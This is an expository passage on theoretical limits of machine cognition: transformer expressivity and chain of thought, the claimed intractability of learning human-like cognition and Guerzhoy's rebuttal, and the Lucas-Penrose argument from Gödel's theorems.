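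A cleverer method might work. To find out whether a light is on after a series of switch flips, one only has to count the flips, and circuits in TC⁰ can count. Counting isn't enough for the cups, because the order of the swaps matters. Mathematicians know shortcuts for four cups but not for five. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) explains why a shortcut for five would be surprising. David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve if their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Since swaps can produce any rearrangement, a fixed-depth method for five cups would put every problem in NC¹ into TC⁰. The limit therefore depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which complexity theorists generally expect to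 be true but nobody has proved.

The cups stand in for many tasks that require keeping a running record, such as following five patients who keep changing beds. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that one can convert any other task in this family into tracking rearrangements. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that tracking identical objects through a video is just as hard.

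The difficulty also appears in trained networks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers on rearrangements and three other tasks, with and without written steps. One layer was enough to tell whether a sum of 0s and 1s was odd or even. On rearrangements and the two other tasks that seem to require working in sequence, networks without written steps needed a great many layers or failed. With written steps, a small number of layers was enough.

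Still, the theoretical limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs. If each round of merging took two layers, a network of eighty layers could in principle merge 2⁴⁰ swaps, about a trillion. So when a large model fails after fifty swaps, it is more likely that training did not produce the merging method, or that the model carries it out unreliably. The limit also doesn't show that people do better, since an onlooker follows the cups one swap at a time too and loses track if the conjuror goes too fast.

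### How much each further step adds

Researchers call written intermediate steps a chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's power depends on the number of these steps. The table combines these results with others that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect. It assumes an input of length *n* and precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

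| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log *n* | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| about *n* | every task of tracking a fixed number of possible states, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time |
| polynomial in *n* | exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |
| unlimited | whatever a Turing machine can solve |

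The fourth row covers every problem that theorists call tractable. The proof that transformers can solve all of them uses slightly idealised versions of attention and the way networks rescale their numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably impractical. For a text of 10,000 tokens, *n*² steps would require a hundred million runs of the whole network.

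Work from 2025 and 2026 has removed some of the idealisations. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues proved the result in the last row for softmax attention, which real language models use. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) lists recent proofs that transformers of constant bit size are Turing complete under suitable assumptions. These constructions do not need the unlimited precision that Pérez and colleagues assumed.

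*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that even slightly more steps let transformers solve problems they otherwise couldn't. For any reasonable number of steps *r*(*n*) that is at least *n*, and any positive ε, transformers can solve more problems with about *r*(*n*)^(1+ε) steps than with about *r*(*n*). For example, some problems can be solved in *n*^1.01 steps but not in any fixed multiple of *n* steps.

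Le and colleagues' proof starts from a known theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. Since transformers and Turing machines can imitate each other with a moderate loss of speed, transformers can solve more problems with *r*⁹ steps than with *r*. To narrow this gap, Le and colleagues pad the input with meaningless symbols, so the same number of steps is smaller relative to the input's length. This lets them show that if raising the exponent from 1 to 1 + ε added nothing, raising it again to 1 + 2ε would add nothing either, and so on up to 9, which contradicts the first result. Unlike the limit on tracking cups without written steps, this theorem does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

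A transformer can also get more steps without writing words. A looped transformer does this by passing its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports proofs that looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, with as many loops as the chain has steps, and that they can do strictly more when that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This fits the cups example, where merging swaps in pairs takes few rounds but a written record takes one step for each swap.

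### Real language models as universal machines

The theorems so far show that suitable weights exist. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) examines whether an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, can act as a universal machine. The paper uses a Lag system, a simple computer whose memory is a string of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string and deletes the first. Schuurmans and colleagues constructed a Lag system with 2,027 rules that imitates a universal Turing machine. They then wrote a single prompt that got Gemini to apply every rule correctly with randomness in its output switched off.

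Because the model got every rule right, repeating the process would run any program on any input if the string could grow without limit. Unlike in normal use of a language model, a simple procedure has to move along the string, show the model the next pair of symbols and append its answer. The model serves as the rule table, which could also be an ordinary list of 2,027 lines. The result therefore shows less about Gemini's intelligence than about how simple a universal machine can be.

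In a sequel, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the system to 1,857 rules and found a prompt with which Meta's Llama 4 applied them all. They then tested untrained networks with random weights. Instead of writing a prompt, they trained two small networks to translate the system's symbols into inputs for the random network and its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, random networks of several designs applied all the rules. The translators may have learned part of the task, but the random networks' own weights never changed.

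Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training adds to a model's "programmability", or how easily someone can find a prompt that makes it do what they want, but isn't the source of its computational power. They infer that a language model's failures at planning or logic don't reveal an inherent computational limit, since some prompt would produce the right behaviour. But someone still has to supply that prompt, and it might have to contain the entire program for the task. And if an untrained network that can't answer any questions is already computationally universal, universality can't explain why a trained model answers them well.

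### From expressing a computation to finding it

These theorems show that a transformer can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, if it can write enough intermediate steps. This removes one objection to parity, that a language model can't carry out a long calculation or follow a long argument because it only predicts the next word, using a fixed number of layers. The objection still has some truth for models that must answer immediately, if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. If human cognition is computable, as the first of the five premises asserts, then some transformer with enough room to write could reproduce it.

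But the theorems do not show that training would find the right weights. Jiang and colleagues' work goes a little further than most, because it also concerns learning. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports that they showed an idealised learning procedure will arrive at the right solution after it has received all the correct strings of some length. But if the strings are a hundred binary symbols long, there can be as many as 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, correct ones. Real training uses a tiny fraction of the possible examples, and it changes the weights in small steps that may never lead to the solution.

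## Whether human-level cognition can be learned from data

Training might fail to find the right weights because engineers use poor methods, or because no method could find them in a reasonable time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that no method could. They claim to have proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning is intractable, a result they call the Ingenia theorem. They grant that human cognition is computable and that the program for it may run quickly, so they dispute only the last of the five premises, that someone can find the program.

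### NP-hardness and reductions

A problem is NP-hard if a fast (polynomial-time) method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and if P and NP are different, none exists.

Researchers usually show that a problem is NP-hard by a reduction, which means showing that a fast method for it would also quickly solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. Suppose that a college has to fit its exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. One known NP-hard problem is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. One can turn any network into a timetabling problem by inventing an exam for each point and, for each link, a student who takes the two exams at its ends. A timetable without clashes then gives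 a colouring, with one colour for each slot. A fast method for every possible timetable would therefore also solve the colouring problem quickly for every network, so timetabling is NP-hard too.

The imaginary students in this reduction can take any combination of exams, but real students mostly take common ones, so a real college's timetable may be easy to draw up.

### Dr Ingenia's problem

Dr Ingenia wants to build a program that behaves like a human being. She can draw examples from a distribution *D*, a source of pairs that each consist of a situation *s* and something a person might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each situation is a string of *n* binary digits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. Van Rooij and colleagues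 call her problem AI-by-Learning:

- **Given:** a maximum program length *K* and a way to draw examples from *D*.
- **Task:** find, with probability at least δ(*n*), a program *A* no longer than *K* for which Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side of the inequality is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. The margin ε(*n*) and the success rate δ(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one divided by some polynomial, such as 1/*n*².

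This standard is very low. If 4 out of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 0.39 per cent of the time. With *n* = 100 and both ε and δ equal to 1/*n*², Dr Ingenia needs a program that succeeds 0.40 per cent of the time, and she may fail to find such a program in 9,999 of 10,000 attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues chose these generous conditions so that the real task could only be harder.

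### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with human cognition. A source produces pairs, each consisting of a string *x* of *n* binary digits and a label *y*, which is 0 or 1. One of two things is true of the source:

1. Some efficient program of length at most *k* always gives the right label.
2. Every program of length at most *k*, however slow, gives the right label with probability at most 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^*c*), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

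The task is to find out which. In the second case, programs do hardly better than a coin toss. With *n* = 10,000 and *c* = 1/2, for example, their advantage is at most 1/2¹⁰⁰.

The two cases can be hard to tell apart, even though they are very different. Any one program is easy to test against the examples, but there are about 2*ᵏ* programs to test, and the examples may give no hint of which is right. Labels that come from a good cipher, for instance, look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved a result that implies Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

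Now suppose that some method *M* solves AI-by-Learning quickly. Someone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and let *M* learn from examples.
2. Test the resulting program on new examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

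If a perfect program exists, *M* must sometimes find a program that beats chance. Even if it succeeds in only one run in 10,000, the probability that 100,000 runs all fail is less than 1 in 20,000. If no program of the permitted length beats chance, *M* can't find one. The procedure therefore almost always gives the right answer, and the number of runs and tests grows only polynomially. So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for an NP-hard problem. The proof assumes, as most complexity theorists do, that NP-hard problems have no fast method, even one that makes random choices.

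### From the theorem to a forecast

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that an AI system created in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of it. They apply this conclusion to language, reasoning and perception because each has to deal with an unlimited range of situations. They argue that building the capacities one by one would not help, because engineers who could quickly build and join the parts could also quickly build the whole. On this view, today's systems are "decoys" that seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously.

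Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would not support a forecast about the next few decades. Intractability concerns how fast the required computation grows as descriptions of situations get longer, not how much is required at any particular length. A method that takes 2^(*n*/100) steps is exponential, but needs only about a thousand steps when *n* is 1,000. A commenter in *computation complexity of agi design*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, made the same point, that an NP-complete problem can be easy in all but extremely large cases. A forecast would require estimates of how long the descriptions of human situations are and how much computation learning takes at that length.

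The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with what existing programs do. Suppose a behaviour is a typed reply of a hundred characters. Almost no random string of that length is even a sentence, so a program that replies sensibly one time in ten does far better than chance. Chatbots easily manage this. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that existing systems do not meet even the theorem's low standard, and cite research in which apparent human-likeness disappeared under closer testing. But a system can make mistakes that no person would make and still do much better than chance.

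### Sorting photographs by brightness

Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies the mistake in the argument. His critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem.

Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the proof is specific to human behaviour. If one replaced human behaviour throughout with the task of classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with labels for what each picture shows, the proof would show that learning this task is intractable. Yet Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had trained a network to do it by 2012. Guerzhoy considers it only remotely possible that they had succeeded at an intractable task. He also offers a simpler example, learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale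 from 0 to 255. The same proof would imply that this task is intractable too, although it is certainly learnable.

Guerzhoy traces the error to the use of *D* for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr Ingenia's problem, *D* is the distribution of human situations and behaviours. In the reduction, however, *M* has to learn from whatever source Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and the appendix requires it to succeed "regardless of the distribution". A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on these other sources, so a proof that no method can succeed on every source would not show that none can learn human behaviour.

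Given the usual assumptions, the reduction shows that no fast method can learn from every distribution that a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have long known roughly this, citing Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. To support their main claim, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that no fast method can learn from the particular distribution of human behaviour.

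The same gap undermines their claim that the real task is at least as hard as Dr Ingenia's. Her perfect data make her problem easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with arbitrary distributions may make it much harder.

### Hard problems with easy cases

Guerzhoy compares the error to calling a particular logical formula hard because the general problem is hard. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to determine whether a formula is true in at least one row of its truth table. SAT is NP-hard, but there is a fast method for 2-SAT, the special case in which the formula is a list of conditions that each offer at most two alternatives.

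Suppose a host has three conditions for a dinner. Ann or Ben must come, at least one of Ben and Cara must stay away, and either Ann stays away or Cara comes. If the host invites Ann, Cara has to come, so Ben has to stay away, and all three conditions hold. Each condition has two alternatives, so ruling one out forces the other, and each guess leads to a chain of consequences that ends in success or contradiction. If a condition says that Ann, Ben or Cara must come, ruling out Ann still leaves a choice, and such choices can multiply until the search becomes enormous.

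Human behaviour, like 2-SAT, might have structure that makes it manageable. Guerzhoy says only that van Rooij and colleagues have not ruled this out.

Another reason a proof of this kind can't be about a single distribution is that a learning method could have the answer built in. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program behaves like people, so a method could ignore the data and print that program. Dr Ingenia, who doesn't know what to print, couldn't use this method, but it is very fast, and its existence would refute a theorem that no fast method exists. A sound proof would therefore need to describe a large family of distributions, such as all the ways that people and cultures might have been, and show that no fast method can learn them all.

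### Why every learner needs a bias

The no-free-lunch theorems in mathematics also seem to make learning impossible in general. Suppose a physician records whether each patient has a rash, a fever and a cough, which gives eight types of patient. She has learned which of the first six types have a certain disease and has to predict the other two. There are four possibilities: both types have it, neither does, only the first does, or only the second does. If she predicts that both have it, she will be right about both types in one case, neither in another, and one type in each of the remaining two, an average of one out of two. Any other prediction has the same average, so if all four possibilities are equally likely, she can expect to do no better than by tossing a coin.

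The no-free-lunch theorem shows that all learners do equally well on unseen cases, when averaged over every possible way of labelling the cases. But almost all of these labellings have no pattern. With a hundred symptoms, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁰⁰ types of patient, and hardly any of the ways to divide them into sick and healthy would make medical sense. The lecture notes *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* warn against inferring from the theorem that AGI is impossible, since an AGI would need to do well only on real-world problems, which have structure.

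To exploit this structure, a learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some generalisations over others. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, the type that succeeded on ImageNet. It applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture, so once it learns to detect a whisker in one corner, it can detect whiskers anywhere. A network without this bias might have to learn to detect whiskers separately at each position. The bias suits photographs because objects look much the same wherever they appear, but it would be a handicap if the meaning of a shape depended entirely on its position.

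Guerzhoy says that inductive bias is not directly at issue in the existing proof, which allows any method. But a repaired proof would have to show that no inductive bias suits human behaviour, not just that a blind search would take too long. Van Rooij and her co-authors may have come close to recognising this. According to a 2024 report on the Dutch site Neerlandistiek, they presented the theorem in a talk as showing that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". An inductive bias is often such an assumption.

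### Attempts to repair the proof

Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour is highly structured, which counts against repairing the proof by claiming that behaviour is so varied that its distribution is almost arbitrary. For example, natural images have parts within parts, and anyone who predicts a chess player's moves can rule out the illegal ones. The proof's only restriction on *D* is that a fast program must be able to generate the examples. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has publicly suggested this restriction is significant, but it admits many sources that are nothing like people, including ones that produce gibberish. A mathematical proof would first need a precise definition of "human-like", and nobody has given one.

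A more promising repair relies on people's ability to follow instructions. Van Rooij and colleagues say that people can in principle compute any computable function with pen and paper. If so, some human behaviour consists of the outputs of arbitrary algorithms. These algorithms include cryptographic hash functions, which scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result. If a machine can't learn hash functions from examples, it seems that it can't learn all of human behaviour.

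Guerzhoy raises several difficulties. People have little working memory, so they would write down intermediate steps. If the data include those steps, learning may become much easier, just as written steps increase what a transformer can compute. If not, the task may become unnatural. For example, someone who encrypts messages with a one-time pad combines each message with a secret string of random symbols that she uses only once. A learner without the pad can't predict what she will write, but that failure is uninteresting, like failing to guess a stranger's password.

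He also doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may use only known algorithms and their close relatives. If the training data contained code for every algorithm that people follow, learning to imitate this part of their behaviour would very likely be tractable. Such code probably exists for the known cases in which people follow algorithms as complicated as a hash function, though nobody has written code that behaves like a person in general.

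Finally, a defender would have to show that the unlearnable part of behaviour matters. Parity only requires matching human learners, and no person could work out a good hash function from its inputs and outputs either. People learn such procedures from instructions, which a machine can also be given. A learner can also treat unpredictable parts of the data as random. Fortnow, in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, argues that machine learning models manage complexity better by using probabilities. For example, a program that imitates someone choosing a password only has to predict that she will pick a jumble of letters, not which one.

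Experiments show that networks have trouble learning algorithms exactly. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) reviews work in which researchers trained transformers to add or multiply numbers with many digits. Even with simplified tasks and specially adapted methods, none of the networks generalised perfectly to longer numbers. Other transformers learned shortcuts for imitating simple machines, which worked almost perfectly on inputs like those in training but not reliably on different ones. This is a weakness, since a person who understands carrying can add numbers of any length, given care and paper. But these networks did much better than chance, so they did not fail in the way the Ingenia theorem would predict. The experiments also tested only particular networks and training methods, whereas the theorem is supposed to cover every possible method.

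### Children and evolution

If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a child's brain already does something very like AI-by-Learning. From a few years of experience, children learn to behave in recognisably human ways far more often than chance. They also learn by asking questions, trying things out and being corrected, but machines can do this too. It would be strange if a computation that every healthy child completes were intractable for all possible methods.

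Children have the advantage of an inherited inductive bias. One example would be the inborn structure that, according to Chomsky, makes language learnable. The human genome has about three billion letters and would fit in less than a gigabyte, so the inherited part of the bias has a fairly short description, though it works only inside a living cell and a developing body. Engineers might be unable to find anything equally good. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never discover the right biases for AGI, but says that, as far as he knows, nobody has proved this.

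Evolution produced creatures with human-level language. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) uses this fact to question the assumption that P and NP are different. If that assumption makes producing such creatures intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy would rather doubt the unproved assumption than believe in so unlikely an event.

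This dilemma seems to leave out a third possibility. An exponential search can succeed without extraordinary luck if the problem is small enough for the resources available, and evolution's resources were vast. So human-level language could take enormous resources to find from scratch, even though it exists. But engineers don't have to start from scratch, because they can study brains and learn from vast amounts of human writing, neither of which evolution had.

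### What a proof would have to settle

In a later paper, Guerzhoy sorts objections to language models by the kind of limit they imply, and finds that a surprising number are about learning. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, argues that human-level language requires a model of how the world works, and that language models lack one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl makes a similar argument about predicting the effects of interventions. Since large enough networks can probably represent such models, Guerzhoy takes the question to be whether networks can learn them from text. Neither LeCun nor Pearl has proved that this is impossible.

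Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case against the claim that present methods will inevitably produce AGI, which Guerzhoy agrees nobody has proved. They go further and argue that anyone who calls success inevitable must have a fast procedure that provably leads to it. That is a fair demand of someone who claims certainty, but a forecaster who thinks success is likely can appeal to evidence that falls short of proof.

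Their advice to cognitive scientists also holds without the theorem. They object to treating an AI system as an explanation of the mind merely because it behaves like a mind. In a news item from Radboud University, where van Rooij works, the researchers compare such systems to tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before they knew what caused the tides. A system could likewise match human behaviour without explaining how the mind produces it.

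No one has proved that machines can't learn human-level cognition from data, or that they will. Guerzhoy thinks that if a language system ever reaches human level, someone will probably demonstrate it before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

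## Gödel's theorem and the claim that mathematicians surpass machines

In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems about the limits of formal proof. Some philosophers think these theorems prove that machines cannot match people at mathematics, because mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no machine could prove. If they are right, human cognition is not computable, so the first of the five premises is false.

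### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. Both must be so exact that a clerk could check mechanically whether a list of statements is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which concerns the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms include *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + S(*y*) = S(*x* + *y*), where S(*y*) is the number after *y*. It also has the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and S(*y*) has it whenever *y* does, then every number has it. To prove that 1 + 1 = 2, one writes 1 as S(0) and applies the second axiom and then the first: S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)), which is 2.

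A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. A system is complete if it proves either the statement or its negation for every statement in its language. The first incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes that some weaker systems are both consistent and complete, such as the arithmetic of addition without multiplication.

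Gödel's proof uses a code that turns statements into numbers. Suppose that 1 stands for the symbol "0" and 2 for the equals sign. The statement 0 = 0 becomes the list 1, 2, 1, which one can pack into a single number as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Anyone can recover the list by factoring 90 into primes. A proof is a list of statements, so it has a number too, and whether one number codes a proof of the statement coded by another becomes a question of arithmetic. Gödel used this to construct a sentence G for which Peano arithmetic proves:

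G if and only if no number codes a proof of G in Peano arithmetic.

Suppose Peano arithmetic proved G. Some number would code the proof, and Peano arithmetic could confirm this by calculation. It would then also prove the negation of G, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it does not prove G. In that case no number codes a proof of G, so G is true. Peano arithmetic cannot prove the negation of G either, as long as it never proves that a number with some checkable property exists when there is none. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found another sentence that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove, assuming only that it is consistent.

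Peano arithmetic can reproduce the first part of this reasoning and prove "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then G". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G and so be inconsistent. The same argument shows that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem.

Neither theorem shows that a statement is unprovable by every method. Koellner (2018) explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that a stronger system, second-order arithmetic, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Second-order arithmetic does not prove its own consistency, but third-order arithmetic proves it, and so on.

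These limits on formal systems also apply to machines. A machine can print every theorem of a formal system by generating all possible lists of statements and printing the last line of each list that is a proof. Conversely, for any machine that proves theorems, there is a formal system with exactly the same theorems. In this debate, mechanism is the thesis that some Turing machine has the same mathematical output as the idealised human mind, which never runs out of time, memory or patience.

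### Lucas against the machine

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel had refuted mechanism:

1. The statements that a machine can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, this system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
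4. So for every such machine there is a truth that a mind can produce and the machine cannot.
5. So the mind is not a machine.

Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first specifies a machine and Lucas then finds its Gödel sentence. He grants that machines may outdo people in nearly every other respect, and that the question they cannot answer is rather trivial. But he argues that a machine lacking even one of the mind's abilities is not an adequate model of the mind.

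Lucas based his argument on Gödel's theorem rather than Turing's theorem about the halting problem, although Turing's is easier to prove and concerns machines directly. In a 1990 talk published as *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas 2003), he explained that Turing's theorem shows that computers cannot do something, but not that people can. He thought Gödel's theorem showed both.

Recognizing Gödel sentences is similar to what mathematicians do when they reflect on their methods and accept a new axiom because the old ones seem to justify it. A defender of parity might consider recognizing Gödel sentences unimportant, but if no machine could accept new axioms this way, that would be a serious limitation.

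### Penrose's knowably sound algorithm

Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose that mathematicians found all their mathematical truths with a sound algorithm, meaning one that proves only true statements, and knew that it was sound. They would then know that it never proves a contradiction, and therefore that its Gödel sentence is true. But the algorithm could not prove this sentence, so they would know a mathematical truth that they could not have found with it. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm".

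According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Penrose builds on his argument against mechanism to hold that consciousness must arise from quantum processes and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics. Some critics reject the argument itself, while others say that his claims about physics would not follow even if it worked.

The word "knowably" makes Penrose's conclusion much weaker than the claim that mathematicians use no algorithm. They might use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound, or one that is not quite sound. Koellner agrees that the conclusion follows on suitable assumptions, but points out that it does not refute mechanism.

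### Knowing that the system is consistent

The standard objection goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the Gödel sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To surpass the machine, a person must also know that the system is consistent.

Recognizing that Peano arithmetic is consistent seems easy, but experts have been wrong about other systems. In 1932 Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness theorems would not apply to a system Church had devised. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser later proved that system inconsistent.

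Knowing whether a system is consistent would sometimes mean solving a famous open problem. Koellner uses the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, works in the same way. Consider the system formed by adding Goldbach's conjecture to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, which can be proved in Peano arithmetic by calculation, so the new system is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all the system's axioms are true, so it is consistent. Nobody can therefore tell whether the system is consistent without settling Goldbach's conjecture. As Koellner says, to assume that the human mind can always tell whether a system is consistent is to assume from the start that it surpasses every machine.

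Lucas replies that a mechanist who proposes a machine as a model of the mind should guarantee that it is consistent, because an inconsistent machine would assert anything and so could not be a serious model. He suggests asking the mechanist whether the machine would assert its own Gödel sentence. If it would, it is inconsistent. If it would not, there is something it does not prove, so it is consistent and the sentence is true. Lucas holds that a mechanist who does not know the answer should find out.

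But mechanism is only the claim that some machine matches the mind. It does not imply that anyone can answer questions about that machine. For the system with Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom, answering Lucas's question would again require settling the conjecture.

Lucas's reply also treats the person and the machine differently. If the person may accept the mechanist's assurance that the machine is consistent, someone could give the machine the same information. The machine already proves that if it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, so with this premise it would derive that original Gödel sentence too. Lucas would object that the extra premise makes it a different machine, but the person has also gained a premise.

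### A machine whose program nobody can identify

Paul Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, argues that Lucas uses "proof" in two senses. Gödel's theorem prevents the machine from deriving the Gödel sentence from its own axioms by its own rules, but Lucas cannot derive it that way either. He can offer an informal argument that relies on more than those axioms and rules, but Gödel's theorem does not obviously show that he has an ability the machine lacks.

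According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benacerraf concludes that he might be a Turing machine but be unable to find out which one. Writing down a machine's Gödel sentence requires an exact description of its program, and a program equivalent to a human mathematician might be too long or complicated for anyone to grasp.

Lucas calls this position vacuous. He asks why anyone should believe that a sealed box contains a machine if the mechanist forbids them to look inside. He also says that other mathematicians could help work out a very complicated Gödel sentence, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he would accept help from computers too.

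However, a claim that something exists can be meaningful and well supported even if nobody can identify it. Detectives may know that one of the guests took the necklace without knowing which. Similarly, someone who thinks that brains work by computable physical laws has a reason to believe mechanism without knowing the program. Help with the calculation does not remove the earlier difficulty either, because engineers can print out every number in a trained neural network and still not know whether all the mathematics it might ever assert is consistent.

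### Machines that make mistakes

Turing set out to refute arguments of this kind in the late 1940s. In a 1947 lecture, he took the theorems to show only that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent, and nobody expects mathematicians to be infallible. In 1950, he added that people often answer questions wrongly too, and that outwitting one machine is a "petty triumph", since nobody can outwit all of them at once.

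Lucas answers that he does not have to beat all machines at once. The mechanist claims that one particular machine is equivalent to the mind, so Lucas only needs to be able to beat whichever machine the mechanist specifies. This is a fair reply to the remark about petty triumphs, but not to the point about mistakes. Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems, since an inconsistent one proves everything, including its Gödel sentence. Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are inconsistent machines.

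Lucas concedes that people contradict themselves, but he compares this to an occasional malfunction. If people were inconsistent machines, he argues, they would be content with their contradictions and willing to assert anything. He considers a machine that, whenever it reaches a contradiction, compares the two proofs and throws out the longer one, but he objects that this rule is arbitrary and irrational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two replies. A person's reasoning might follow a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything, or the contradiction might lie so deep that she never comes across it.

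The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that learns from its mistakes. It would provisionally accept unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and drop them if they led to a contradiction. Lucas replied that as long as the machine revises its beliefs by definite rules, it has a Gödel sentence like any other machine.

Some simple machines seem to settle on beliefs that are not the theorems of any formal system. A machine could start by assuming that every program will run forever. It could then run all the programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and withdraw the assumption about any program that halts. In the long run it would withdraw every false assumption and keep every true one. No machine could list only the surviving assumptions, because that list, together with a list of the programs that halt, would solve the halting problem. But a machine can list the theorems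 of any formal system, so the surviving assumptions are not the theorems of one, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to them in the way Lucas needs.

The machine in this example has no insight into programs, and it can never announce that a belief is final. But mathematicians also withdraw results they thought they had proved. If a fair comparison allows both sides to make mistakes and correct them, one can't simply equate the machine's considered opinions with the theorems of a formal system.

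### Mathematicians who die

Real mathematicians are also finite. The philosopher David Boyer pointed out that after a person's death, a machine could store every statement she produced in her lifetime, much as Block's table stores conversations. Lucas replies that the question is what a living person could still do, since she has not yet done everything she can.

This is reasonable, but it means that the argument concerns an idealised mind, and it is not clear how ideal that mind is. To test Lucas and Penrose's argument, Koellner grants them very generous assumptions, including that this mind knows every truth of elementary logic. Most of these truths contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, so no human has such a mind. If real mathematicians fall far short of it, a machine could fall short of it too and still match them.

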